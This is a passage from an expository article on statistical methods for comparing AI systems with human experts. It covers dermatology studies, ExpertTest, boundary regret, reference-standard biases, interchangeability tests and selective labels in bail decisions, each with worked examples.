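The argument about the direction of the bias assumes that extra information can't hurt, and this last finding complicates it. An interview can hurt if the interviewer gives too much weight to a candidate's charm or nervousness and too little to the school record. If Sarbin's counsellors did this, they might have matched the equation had they seen only the two numbers. Their loss is good evidence that a college shouldn't rely on counsellors who work this way, but weaker evidence that they would do worse than the equation with the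 same facts. The studies with interviews may also have differed in other ways, so the surest way to find out whether the extra information hurts is to test the same experts with and without it.

### The same dermatologists with and without the patient's details

In *Man against machine*, Haenssle, Fink and colleagues (2018) compared 58 dermatologists with a neural network trained to recognise melanoma. The dermatologists first judged 100 magnified images of skin lesions with no other information. According to *AI surpasses dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer*, ecancer's news report on the study, they judged the same lesions again four weeks later, now with close-up photographs and details such as the patient's age, sex and the position of the lesion. The network had only the magnified images throughout.

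From the images alone, the dermatologists had a mean sensitivity of 86.6% and a mean specificity of 71.3%. In the second round, with the additional information, their sensitivity was 88.9%, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and their specificity rose significantly to 75.7%. Because the network produces a score, the researchers could set its cut-off to match the dermatologists' sensitivity. Its specificity was then 82.5%, higher than theirs in both rounds. The second round makes the result more convincing because the dermatologists' lower specificity can't be explained only by their not having the patient's age or a second photograph.

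A second study, *Man against machine reloaded* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2020), reached a different result. It tested 96 dermatologists against a network already sold in Europe as a medical device. The 100 new cases covered a much wider range of skin conditions. For each case, the dermatologists said whether the lesion was malignant and whether they would treat or remove it, follow it up, or leave it alone. They answered first from the magnified image and then with a close-up photograph and the patient's age, sex and lesion site.

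| Share of correct answers | Magnified image only | With photograph and patient details |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' diagnoses | 80.1% | 85.7% |
| Dermatologists' management decisions | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Network | 84.0% | not tested |

The network was four points ahead of the dermatologists when they diagnosed from the image alone, but about two points behind when they had full information and decided how to manage the lesion. Much of this swing came from the change of question rather than from the added information, since the dermatologists' accuracy rose by almost four points on identical images when they were asked what to do instead of what the lesion was. Their final two-point lead is also less certain than the reported p = 0.003 suggests, because the test treated the network's 84% as exact, although it came from only 100 lesions and has a confidence interval from 76% to 90%.

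Comparing a system with dermatologists on single images is a reasonable way to find out which reads a single image better, but it is misleading to present the result as a test of dermatology. Haenssle and colleagues conclude that such comparisons are inadequate because dermatologists learn to integrate several kinds of information, which seems too strong a conclusion.

In both studies, the dermatologists judged the image alone first. Some of their improvement could have come from a second look at the same lesion, especially in the later study, where the second screen came directly after the first. An evaluator could avoid this by giving each dermatologist half the cases with the details and half without, then switching the halves for the next dermatologist. Each case would then appear under both conditions without anyone seeing it twice.

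Only the dermatologists could use the extra information in these studies, because the networks took only magnified images. A program can easily use a photograph, an age and a body site. Haenssle and colleagues cite earlier work in which two networks, one for close-ups and one for magnified images, did better together than either alone. When information is this easy to convert into input, giving it to the system would be a better test than arguing about how much it helped the dermatologists.

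### Detecting private information in an expert who loses

An expert can be less accurate than a system and still know something useful that it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome *Y* that depends on a recorded fact *X* and an unrecorded fact *U*:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

The program knows only *X*. The expert knows both but uses them crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative:

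expert's answer = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + noise

The noise in the second equation is the expert's own inconsistency. In one version of the example, *X* falls anywhere between −2 and 2 with equal probability, *U* falls anywhere between −1 and 1, and each noise term has a variance of 1. The program's best prediction is *X*, and its mean squared error is 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, where the 1/3 comes from *U* and the 1 from the noise in the outcome. The expert's is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 1 = 2.67, twice as large. But a program that also received the expert's answer could do better than either. It could subtract sign(*X*) from that answer, which leaves noisy information about *U*, and add a quarter of the remainder to its own prediction. Its error would then fall to 1.21.

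Real datasets don't include *U*, so an evaluator has to detect it indirectly. Alur and colleagues propose a test for this called ExpertTest. Its null hypothesis is that the expert's answer and the outcome are independent given *X*. This means that among cases with identical recorded data, the expert's answer doesn't help predict which will turn out badly. ExpertTest has four steps.

1. Pair the cases so that the two in each pair have the same recorded data, or as nearly the same as possible.

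2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two answers, so that each case gets the answer meant for the other. On tails, leave them alone. Repeat the whole round many times to make, say, 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

3. Compute the expert's total error on the real data and on each shuffled version.

4. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled versions in which the expert's error is at least as small as it really was. If the expert has no private information, a swap is as likely to help as to hurt, and the real data should look like any of the shuffled versions.

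The sonographer in the ultrasound example might also talk to each mother about her earlier births, which the record omits. In each of the four invented pairs below, the two pregnancies have identical images and records. All weights are in grams.

| Pair | Weights on the scale | Sonographer's estimates | Total error | Total error after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 and 3,800 | 3,300 and 3,700 | 200 | 1,000 |
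| 2 | 3,500 and 4,000 | 3,600 and 3,800 | 300 | 700 |
| 3 | 3,900 and 4,300 | 4,000 and 4,300 | 100 | 700 |
| 4 | 3,400 and 3,600 | 3,550 and 3,450 | 300 | 100 |

Her total error is 900 grams. Four pairs can be swapped or left alone in only 2⁴ = 16 ways, so we can check them all instead of sampling at random. Swapping pair 4 alone lowers the total to 700, and every other set of swaps raises it. Two of the 16 arrangements, including her real answers, are at least as good as her real answers, so p = 2/16 = 0.125. (ExpertTest breaks ties by a coin toss, which would give about 0.09.) This is weak evidence that the conversations helped. Even if every set of swaps had raised her error, p would be 1/16 = 0.0625, so a real test needs many more pairs.

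### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors must decide whether to admit such patients or send them home. To help with this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Under guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely be sent home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back with bleeding within 30 days.

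| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Patients scoring above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Patients scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Patients scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Patients scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A hospital that admitted everyone scoring above 1 would admit almost as many of the patients in danger as the physicians did, and fewer of the others. On these figures, using the score is arguably better than relying on the physicians' judgment, and someone who looked only at accuracy might let the score decide admissions.

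The researchers then used ExpertTest to compare 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine of the score's inputs. In 956 pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions changed nothing, because the two patients had the same outcome or the physicians had made the same decision for both. In the other 44, one patient did badly and one did well, and the physicians had admitted only one of them. In 42 of these pairs, they had admitted the patient who did badly. The p-value was below 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can give.

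The physicians may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score leaves them out, and a patient's electronic record may not mention them. Alur and colleagues conclude that no algorithm restricted to the nine inputs could fully capture what the physicians knew.

But this conclusion does not apply to a program that can read the whole record. Some of what the physicians knew may have been in the file, including the exact laboratory values, which the score rounds into a few bands. When the researchers paired patients on the unrounded values, swaps made the physicians look worse in 36 of the 1,000 pairs and better in 6. The evidence for private information remained strong but was less lopsided than 42 to 2. These pairs were only close matches, so the p-value is also less exact.

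A more serious problem is that the decision may have influenced the outcome. Suppose two identical patients are both bleeding slowly, and the physician admits one and sends the other home. The specialist on the ward treats the first, which counts as a correct admission, while the second recovers without treatment, which counts as a correct discharge. The physician gets credit for telling apart two patients who didn't differ. Alur and colleagues point out that a different doctor usually decides on the procedure and that their data included later readmissions to the same hospital system, both of which reduce the problem. They acknowledge, though, that ExpertTest does not account for decisions that change outcomes.

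Pairing is also difficult for large inputs such as chest X-rays, because no two are the same. An evaluator can instead pair cases by the system's output. In the bleeding study, pairing patients by their total score gave nearly the same result, with 36 harmful swaps and 3 helpful ones. This version may be more useful for a commercial product, because it measures whether experts can tell apart cases that the product rates the same, and it works even if the vendor keeps the model secret.

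### Knowledge that changes no decision

Even if ExpertTest has established that the experts know something extra, consulting them may not be worthwhile. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a hospital benefits from a doctor's extra knowledge only when it changes the best action. A radiologist who raises the probability of pneumonia from 60% to 95% has added a lot of information, but if the hospital's threshold for treatment is 50%, the patient gets the same treatment.

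They measure this with boundary regret, which is the expected loss from sticking with the system's choice after hearing the expert. Let *b* be the probabilities of the possible conditions once someone has combined the system's estimate with the expert's opinion. Let *R*(*a*, *b*) be the expected reward of action *a* under those probabilities, and let *a*<sub>S</sub> be the action the system would have chosen alone. Then

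boundary regret = max<sub>*a*</sub> *R*(*a*, *b*) − *R*(*a*<sub>S</sub>, *b*).

The expected loss from keeping the system's choice after hearing the expert is zero whenever that choice is still the best one. Shah and colleagues proved that this loss, averaged over everything the expert might say, equals the value of consulting the expert, and they checked the result with the proof assistant Lean.

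In the ultrasound example, suppose the program estimates a 20% probability that a baby weighs 4,000 grams or more. The obstetrician discusses a caesarean if the probability is above a threshold. With a reward of 1 for either correct choice and 0 for a mistake, the threshold is 1/2. If the reward for a discussion with the mother of a heavy baby is 5 instead, the threshold falls to 1/6. The table gives the boundary regret for three probabilities that the obstetrician might reach after hearing from the sonographer.

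| Probability after consulting her | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1/2, the program alone would advise against a discussion, and the sonographer's opinion changes that only if it raises the probability to 70%. Having the discussion then has an expected value of 0.7 and skipping it 0.3, so ignoring her would lower the expected value by 0.4. At a threshold of 1/6, her knowledge is the same, but the program already recommends a discussion, so her opinion matters only if it lowers the probability to 10%.

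Shah and colleagues looked for this effect in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. They combined an image classifier with five radiologists' readings of 500 X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each radiologist, they treated the majority view of the other four as the correct answer. For each pair, they calculated how much the radiologist's reading improved the predicted probability for each image, and correlated this improvement with the boundary regret.

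| Threshold for acting | Average correlation | Pairs with any boundary regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 |
| 1/6 | −0.051 | 25 of 25 |
| 5/6 | −0.112 | 7 of 25 |

At a threshold of 1/2, the readings that improved the prediction most also tended to be worth having. At 5/6, this relationship disappeared. The classifier seldom gave probabilities that high, so a radiologist's opinion rarely moved a case across the threshold. Even among the tenth of images on which the classifier and radiologist disagreed most, an average of 97.4% had no boundary regret.

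The negative sign at 5/6 deserves little weight because it comes from seven pairs that share radiologists and X-rays. The drop from 25 pairs to 7 is more informative. The radiologists read the same X-rays as the classifier, so they contributed a different reading, not private information in the strict sense. Someone who had examined the patient might have shifted the probabilities further.

The distinction matters most when experts have time for only some of the cases. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues let the radiologists review 10% of the images at a threshold of 1/2, and compared ways of choosing the images. Choosing by expected boundary regret added 0.088 to the average reward per case, and choosing the cases closest to the threshold added 0.074. Choosing the cases where the radiologist would probably improve the prediction most added 0.046, slightly more than the 0.039 from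 choosing at random. A hospital without the data to estimate boundary regret could still get most of the benefit by sending its borderline cases to a radiologist.

Despite this criticism, the bleeding study still shows that the physicians' knowledge affected whom they admitted. Alur and colleagues describe extra information as necessary but not sufficient for a human and machine together to outperform the machine alone. But they count it as a strength that their result stays the same however one weighs missed patients against needless admissions. In a yes-or-no decision, each swap that matters adds or removes one error of each kind, so the weights never change whether the swap helps or hurts. The value of consulting the physicians does depend on those weights, and a p-value from ExpertTest can't measure it.

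Boundary regret depends on the list of actions. Shah and colleagues assume a fixed list, but a doctor who notices something odd at the bedside may order another scan or keep the patient overnight. If an evaluator offers only "treat" and "don't treat", a suspicion that raises the probability of disease from 5% to 30% may appear worthless. If the list also includes "order a scan", the same suspicion could change the patient's care.

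## What counts as the right answer when experts disagree?

In the ultrasound example, the right answer comes from a scale. But if 13 specialists measure the wall of a heart on the same image, their answers will vary, and there is no scale to check them against. An evaluator can choose among four main sources for the reference standard, and each can hide a different kind of error.

| Source | Example | What it can hide |
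|---|---|---|
| A later outcome | Whether a released defendant commits a new crime | Cases whose outcome nobody sees, and outcomes that the decision itself changed |
| A more definitive test | A biopsy or an operation | Patients who never had the test, and findings it doesn't cover |
| A panel's consensus | Three consultants settle on a diagnosis | Mistakes that every member makes, and doubts that disappeared in discussion |
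| The average of several experts | The mean of 13 measurements | Mistakes that push every expert in the same direction |

A more definitive test is often missing or incomplete, even though it seems the safest choice. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) gives the example of MRI scans of patients with worn spines. Many of these patients have no surgical findings to compare with the scan, and surgeons who operate usually can't assess the bone marrow, which MRI shows.

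Researchers sometimes use the existing test as the standard for the new one instead. Omoumi and Obuchowski warn that this usually exaggerates the new test's accuracy, because the two tests often make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 patients have a fracture and the old scan misses 20 of them. If the new scan misses the same 20, its sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is really 80%. If the new scan finds those 20, they will count as false alarms.

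Rechecking an expert reference can also leave mistakes undetected. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* (2025), ChatGPT and a group of medical professionals judged which patients were eligible for breast cancer trials. Two physicians had set the reference answers beforehand, and they re-examined any answer from which ChatGPT or the professionals deviated. This catches slips, but it misses any mistake that everyone made, because no one deviated from the reference. Rechecking a random sample of the undisputed answers would give some idea of how many such mistakes remain.

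### Thirteen experts measure dogs' hearts

Stowell, Kallassy and colleagues (2024), in *Automated echocardiographic left ventricular dimension assessment in dogs using artificial intelligence*, used the average of a large panel as the right answer. Their neural network marks four points on an ultrasound image of a dog's heart. The points give the thickness of the septum (the wall between the two ventricles), the internal diameter of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), and the thickness of the left ventricle's outer or "free" wall. The network learned from 1,914 images, each labelled once by one person. Thirteen veterinary experts labelled 72% of them and five trainees labelled the rest.

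For the test, the researchers took two images from each of 50 new scans, one with the heart full (diastole) and one with it contracted (systole). The 13 experts each measured all 100 images twice, without seeing their own earlier marks or anyone else's. The reference standard for each measurement was the mean of the resulting 26 readings. The researchers compared the spread of the network's errors around this mean with the spread of the individual experts' errors.

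| Measurement | Spread of experts' errors (SD, cm) | Spread of network's errors (SD, cm) | p for the difference in spread | Network's average error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septum, diastole | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.61 | +0.05 |
| Diameter, diastole | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Free wall, diastole | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.004 | +0.01 |
| Septum, systole | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.84 | +0.05 |
| Diameter, systole | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.96 | +0.03 |
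| Free wall, systole | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.44 | +0.01 |

On five of the six measurements, the spread of the network's errors did not differ significantly from that of the experts' errors. On the sixth, the free wall in diastole, the network's errors were clearly more spread out. The study's abstract gives the experts' spread there as 0.20 cm, which would make the network's errors less spread out than the experts', but the results section agrees with the table. Stowell and colleagues conclude that the network's performance is "indistinguishable from that of experts", which is too strong given the free-wall result.

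The network's measurements were also slightly too large on average. Its three average errors of +0.05 cm were statistically significant, but the standard deviation (SD) doesn't capture them because it measures spread around the average error. Including them makes little difference here. For the septum in diastole, the typical error becomes √(0.11² + 0.05²) = 0.12 cm, the same as the experts'.

A good average can still include bad individual readings. In one image, the network measured the chamber along a diagonal path, which Stowell and colleagues call unacceptable. The experts had difficulties too, disagreeing about where along a wall to measure even though they generally agreed on its thickness. Veterinary cardiology has no agreed guideline on the location.

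### When an expert's own answer is part of the reference

The mean of 26 readings includes each expert's own two but none from the network. Each expert was therefore scored partly against their own readings, which makes the experts look better than they are.

The size of the bias is easy to derive. Let *t* be the true value, and let expert *i* read *t* + *e*<sub>i</sub>. Suppose that the errors of the *n* experts are independent, average out to zero and have variance *s*². The panel mean is then *t* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average of the errors and has variance *s*²/*n*. Since *e*<sub>i</sub> makes up one *n*th of *ē*, the covariance of the two is also *s*²/*n*. The expert's expected squared distance from the panel mean is

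E(*e*<sub>i</sub> − *ē*)² = *s*² + *s*²/*n* − 2*s*²/*n* = *s*²(1 − 1/*n*).

An equally good outsider makes an error *e*<sub>0</sub> that plays no part in *ē*, so the last term disappears:

E(*e*<sub>0</sub> − *ē*)² = *s*² + *s*²/*n* = *s*²(1 + 1/*n*).

On average, an equally good outsider's squared error is (*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1) times a panel member's. This makes the outsider look twice as bad when *n* = 3, 50% worse when *n* = 5, and 17% worse when *n* = 13.

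In the dog study, the bias is at most 17%, which would apply if each expert's two readings were identical. If the two readings were as independent as readings from different people, the panel would in effect have 26 members and the bias would be 8%. Even a 17% increase in squared error is only an 8% increase in centimetres. On the free wall in diastole, the experts had a spread of 0.10 cm and the network 0.13 cm. An outsider as good as the experts would have had a spread of up to 0.11 cm, so the bias explains only part of the gap between the network and the experts.

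An evaluator can remove the bias by leaving each expert out of their own reference. Scoring expert *i* against the mean of the other *n* − 1 experts gives an expected squared distance of *s*²(1 + 1/(*n* − 1)). An equally good system scored against the same *n* − 1 experts has the same expected distance. The evaluator repeats this for every expert and averages the results. If the experts read each case twice, the evaluator has to leave both of expert *i*'s readings out of the reference.

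Suppose three sonographers estimate a baby's weight at 3,600, 3,900 and 4,200 grams. The third is 300 grams above the panel mean of 3,900, but 450 grams above the mean of her two colleagues, because her own estimate raised the panel mean. With *n* experts, each expert's distance from the mean of the others is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the distance from the panel mean, so anyone with the published deviations can correct them.

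The system must be scored against the same reduced panels as the experts. If each of three experts is scored against the other two but the system is scored against all three, the bias reverses, and the system's squared error comes out 11% lower than that of an equally good expert.

Majority votes create the same problem. Suppose three doctors answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each doctor will agree with the majority 84% of the time, because a doctor is outvoted only when both colleagues give the opposite answer. An equally accurate outsider will agree with the majority only 74% of the time. Some rules favor the panel even more. One standard in *Blinded, bias-controlled multi-rater evaluation of human-versus-AI brain metastasis segmentation* (2026) accepted every tumour that either of two physicians had marked, so only the AI could raise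 a false alarm.

### Could the system replace a member of the panel?

Another way to avoid this bias is to do without a reference standard and test whether the system disagrees with the experts more than they disagree with each other. Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, developed such a test to find out whether one type of scan can replace another. If *T* is the new method's answer on a case, and *R* and *R*′ are two answers from the existing method, the individual equivalence index is

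*γ* = E(*T* − *R*)² − E(*R*′ − *R*)².

When the system is as good as the experts and all errors are independent, both terms equal 2*s*² and *γ* is zero. More generally,

*γ* = (*μ*<sub>T</sub> − *μ*<sub>R</sub>)² + *σ*<sub>T</sub>² − *σ*<sub>R</sub>²,

where the *μ*s are the average answers and the *σ*²s are the variances. A steadier system can therefore make up for some bias. If experts have a standard deviation of 5 months when they judge the age of a child's bones, a program with a standard deviation of 4 could read 3 months too high and still have *γ* = 9 + 16 − 25 = 0.

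The evaluator chooses a limit for *γ* in advance, and the new method passes only if the data show that *γ* is below that limit. Without this comparison, plain agreement can be misleading. In one of Obuchowski and colleagues' examples, a semi-automated method chose the same size of replacement heart valve as manual measurement for 87.6% of patients, but switching to it would have increased disagreement by between 1.7 and 12.2 percentage points.

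In *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort*, Gräfe, Beeskow and colleagues (2023) applied the index to an AI program that estimates bone age from hand X-rays. Two radiologists and an endocrinologist read the same images. For the 243 children in the age range the program is meant for, *γ* was −14.3 (in squared months), with a 95% confidence interval from −27.6 to −1.1. The negative value means that the program differed from the doctors less than the doctors differed from one another.

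Gräfe and colleagues conclude that the program is interchangeable with experts for both boys and girls, but the evidence for boys is weaker than this suggests. The program's readings for boys were 3.4 months too high on average, and the interval for *γ* ran from −26.0 to 12.7, so the program might be worse than the doctors. Gräfe and colleagues also describe the study as independent of the manufacturer, although the program's maker, Image Biopsy Lab, is among the authors' affiliations.

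The same study makes a comparison that favors the system. It reports a correlation measure of 0.99 between the program and the average of the three doctors, compared with 0.98 among the doctors. The average is easier to agree with because it is less noisy than one doctor's answer. Under the earlier assumptions, the expected squared distance is 1.33*s*² between the doctors' average and a program as good as they are, and 2*s*² between two doctors. The higher correlation is therefore not evidence that the program is better than a doctor.

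Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration extended the index to outlines, such as the border of a tumour, in *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*. Their test assumes that the system and the experts are similar, then looks for evidence that they differ. In simulations with 2 to 9 readers and 100 to 500 images, it wrongly rejected similar systems about 5% of the time. But a small study will often miss a real difference, so passing the test in one is little evidence that the system is similar to the experts. Obuchowski and colleagues instead assume that the system and the experts differ unless the data show otherwise.

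The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, serves a similar purpose for language models that label text or images. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents the test, which has four steps and is designed for panels of at least three people.

1. Leave one expert out. On each case, measure how closely the system's answer matches the remaining experts' answers, and how closely the left-out expert's answer does.

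2. Calculate the share of cases on which the system does at least as well as the left-out expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the system. Ties count toward both.

3. Test whether the system's share is greater than the expert's share minus an allowance *ε*, which reflects how much cheaper the system is.

4. Repeat this for every expert, correcting for the number of tests. The system passes if it wins against at least half of them.

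Calderon and colleagues set the allowance, *ε*, at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled people and 0.1 for crowd workers. With *ε* = 0.2, a system that does at least as well as an expert on 70% of cases can win even though the expert does at least as well as the system on 85%. A pass means the system is good enough given its lower cost, which is a weaker claim than being as good as an expert.

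Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On a dataset of skin-lesion images, the models passed when judging colour, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on shape, such as an irregular border. A hospital could therefore use a model to record colour and have a dermatologist assess shape.

The alt-test requires the same people to label every case. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly draws three human answers per case, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much the agreement falls. It tolerates a 10% increase in disagreement, so an agreement score of 0.60 among humans may fall to 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI, on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each, the models passed in 95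 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

Both tests become too easy to pass when the human experts perform poorly. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Evaluators should also report who the experts were, since the easiest way to make a system pass is to compare it with weak ones.

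### Mistakes that every expert makes

None of these methods can detect an error that the whole panel shares. Suppose each expert's error is *e*<sub>i</sub> = *c* + *u*<sub>i</sub>, where *c* is the same for everyone. The panel's average error is then *c* + *ū*, and an expert's difference from the panel mean is *u*<sub>i</sub> − *ū*, which no longer includes *c*. The shared error also cancels when experts are compared in pairs, so the panel can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

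If a system learned from the same experts' labels, it probably learned *c* as well. Suppose every sonographer in a hospital learned a technique that makes babies seem 200 grams heavier than they are. For a baby who weighs 3,700 grams, the panel mean is 3,900. A program trained on the sonographers' labels estimates 3,920 and appears to be off by 20 grams, when it is really off by 220. A program that gave the correct weight would appear to be off by 200.

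Stowell and colleagues warn that a network will reflect the biases of the people who trained it, and they recommend testing it with a broad range of experts. But the 13 experts on their test panel had also labelled most of the training images. Disagreement within the panel could expose a bias held by one or two experts, but a bias shared by all 13 would have made the network look accurate. A shared bias is quite possible because the images show a view of the heart that most vets don't normally use for these measurements.

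*Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT* describes a model trained on one expert's stroke outlines and tested against those of two others. Using different experts for testing prevents the model from getting credit for copying the first expert's quirks, but it can't reveal a mistake that all three learned in their training as radiologists.

The tests for replacing a panel member have the same limitation. Calderon and colleagues proved that a system gets the best possible score on their measure for comparing systems by always giving the panel's majority answer, or the panel's mean if the answers are numbers. A system that corrected the panel's mistakes would score lower. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the humans.

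One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, had original labels that were treated as correct and used as an independent standard. The average person labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This result is reassuring for recognising everyday objects, where people seldom share a mistake, but it is weaker evidence for medicine, where a whole profession may have learned the same wrong rule.

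### When the outcome is known only for some cases

A later outcome can reveal a mistake that every expert makes, but often the outcome is known for only some cases. A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date if released. Researchers can check that prediction only for the defendants the judge releases. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

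D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into the problem of missing outcomes while working with a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a program would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no records when the program would have approved a loan that the officer had refused. An evaluator who drops the cases without records tests the program only on people the experts had already judged safe.

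Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed comparing decision-makers on two observable figures: the share of people they release, and the share of all their cases where the person is released and then offends. To test an algorithm, the evaluator starts with the most lenient judge, because that judge's cases have the most known outcomes. In the invented example below, each judge has 100 similar defendants.

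| Who decides | Released | Released and commit a new crime |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |
| Algorithm, jailing 20 more of the lenient judge's 90 | 70 | 8 |

The algorithm chooses the 20 riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judge released and detains them. It then releases as many people as the strict judge, with four fewer new crimes, and the outcome of every person it releases is known.

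This works only if the two judges see similar defendants. Several groups, including Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), therefore studied courts where cases reach judges more or less at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that such studies use the differences between judges' decision rates to estimate how an algorithm would perform.

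Even with these remedies, nobody learns what the ten people whom the lenient judge jailed would have done, so the comparison can't test an algorithm that releases more than 90%. The lenient judge may also have jailed those ten because of something in the courtroom that no file records. If so, the algorithm benefits from the judge's private information and might do worse if it had to decide all 100 cases itself.

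Some studies that rely on differences between judges assume that a judge who is stricter overall is stricter with every kind of person. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives a counterexample. Three judges decide whether people are liable for negligence, and 60% of those people were negligent. The first judge finds 95% of the negligent and 5% of the careful people liable, or 59% overall. The third finds 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful people liable, or 51% overall. The first judge looks stricter but is just more accurate, and a careful person is nine times as likely to be found liable by the third judge as by the first.

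Ben-Michael and colleagues used a randomized trial to avoid some of these assumptions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release people on a signature alone or require cash bail. In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge also saw the recommendation of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment.

Randomization lets us compare the judge's accuracy with and without the score, even though we don't know either accuracy. Suppose the two groups are the same size and contain the same number of people who would offend if released. If 50 released people offend in the first group and 40 in the second, the judge must have required bail from ten more would-be offenders in the second group, whatever the total is. In the actual trial, the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

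Testing the score by itself is harder. In the 943 hearings without it, the judge required cash bail from 89 people who would have been released on a signature under the score. The judge could have been right about all of them or none, depending on how many would have offended if released, so these cases alone leave a range of almost 19 percentage points for the difference between the judge's error rate and the score's. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed this range by combining both halves of the trial, which D'Amour notes gives tighter limits than using only the most lenient decision-maker.

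Even with this uncertainty, the score made significantly more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. In particular, it tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. This result depends on counting a needless demand for bail as heavily as a release that ends in a crime, and someone who cared much more about preventing crime might reach a different conclusion.

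Hospitals have the same problem when doctors biopsy only suspicious moles. But evaluators can follow the other patients for a few years and see which of them develop melanoma, whereas they can't find out later what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

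## How is error measured when the answer is a number, a position or an outline?

Once evaluators have a reference standard, they must decide how to measure an answer's distance from it. In the ultrasound example, the program had the lower mean absolute error and the sonographer had the lower mean squared error. The right metric depends on what the hospital does with the estimates.

### The same errors under four metrics

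Suppose a program and a radiologist each mark the centre of a small lump on scans of five patients, and a surgeon aims a biopsy needle at the mark. The program's marks are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 mm from the true centre, while the radiologist's are all 4 mm away.

| Metric | Program | Radiologist | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 3 mm | 4 mm | Program |
| Root mean squared error | 5 mm | 4 mm | Radiologist |
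| Share within 2 mm | 80% | 0% | Program |
| Share within 5 mm | 80% | 100% | Radiologist |

The root mean squared error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in millimetres rather than square millimetres. For the program it is √((1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 121)/5) = 5 mm. The root mean squared error equals the mean absolute error when all the misses are the same size, as the radiologist's are, and is larger otherwise. A wide gap between the two, like the program's 5 mm and 3 mm, suggests a few large misses.

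Whether the radiologist or the program does better depends on the size of the lumps. If they are 10 mm across, any needle within 5 mm of the centre hits, so the radiologist's marks work for every patient and the program's fail for one in five. If they are 4 mm across, the radiologist's marks fail for every patient and the program's work for four in five. The program has the lower mean absolute error in both cases, so that metric would mislead a surgeon whose patients have the larger lumps.

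All four metrics ignore the direction of a miss. If the radiologist always marks 4 mm too far to the left, the surgeon can aim 4 mm to the right of her marks and hit every lump of either size. The same kind of adjustment can't correct the program's single 11 mm miss. Evaluators should record the direction of each error and check whether the errors cancel out on average.

### Working from the use to the metric

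The needle example suggests a general method.

1. Find out what the user does with the answer. A surgeon aims at it, while a hospital manager might add up hundreds of such answers to plan beds.

2. Work out which errors would change what the user does. An obstetrician who discusses a caesarean from 4,000 grams doesn't need to know whether a baby weighs 3,100 or 3,300 grams. If only one cut-off matters, the answer is really a decision, and the metric should treat it as one.

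3. Express the error in the user's own unit, such as millimetres, days or nautical miles. A ratio is suitable when the harm depends on proportion. For predictions of how long a patient will live, Henderson, Jones and Stare proposed accepting any prediction within a factor of two, so that "2 months" counts as right if the patient dies after one to four months.

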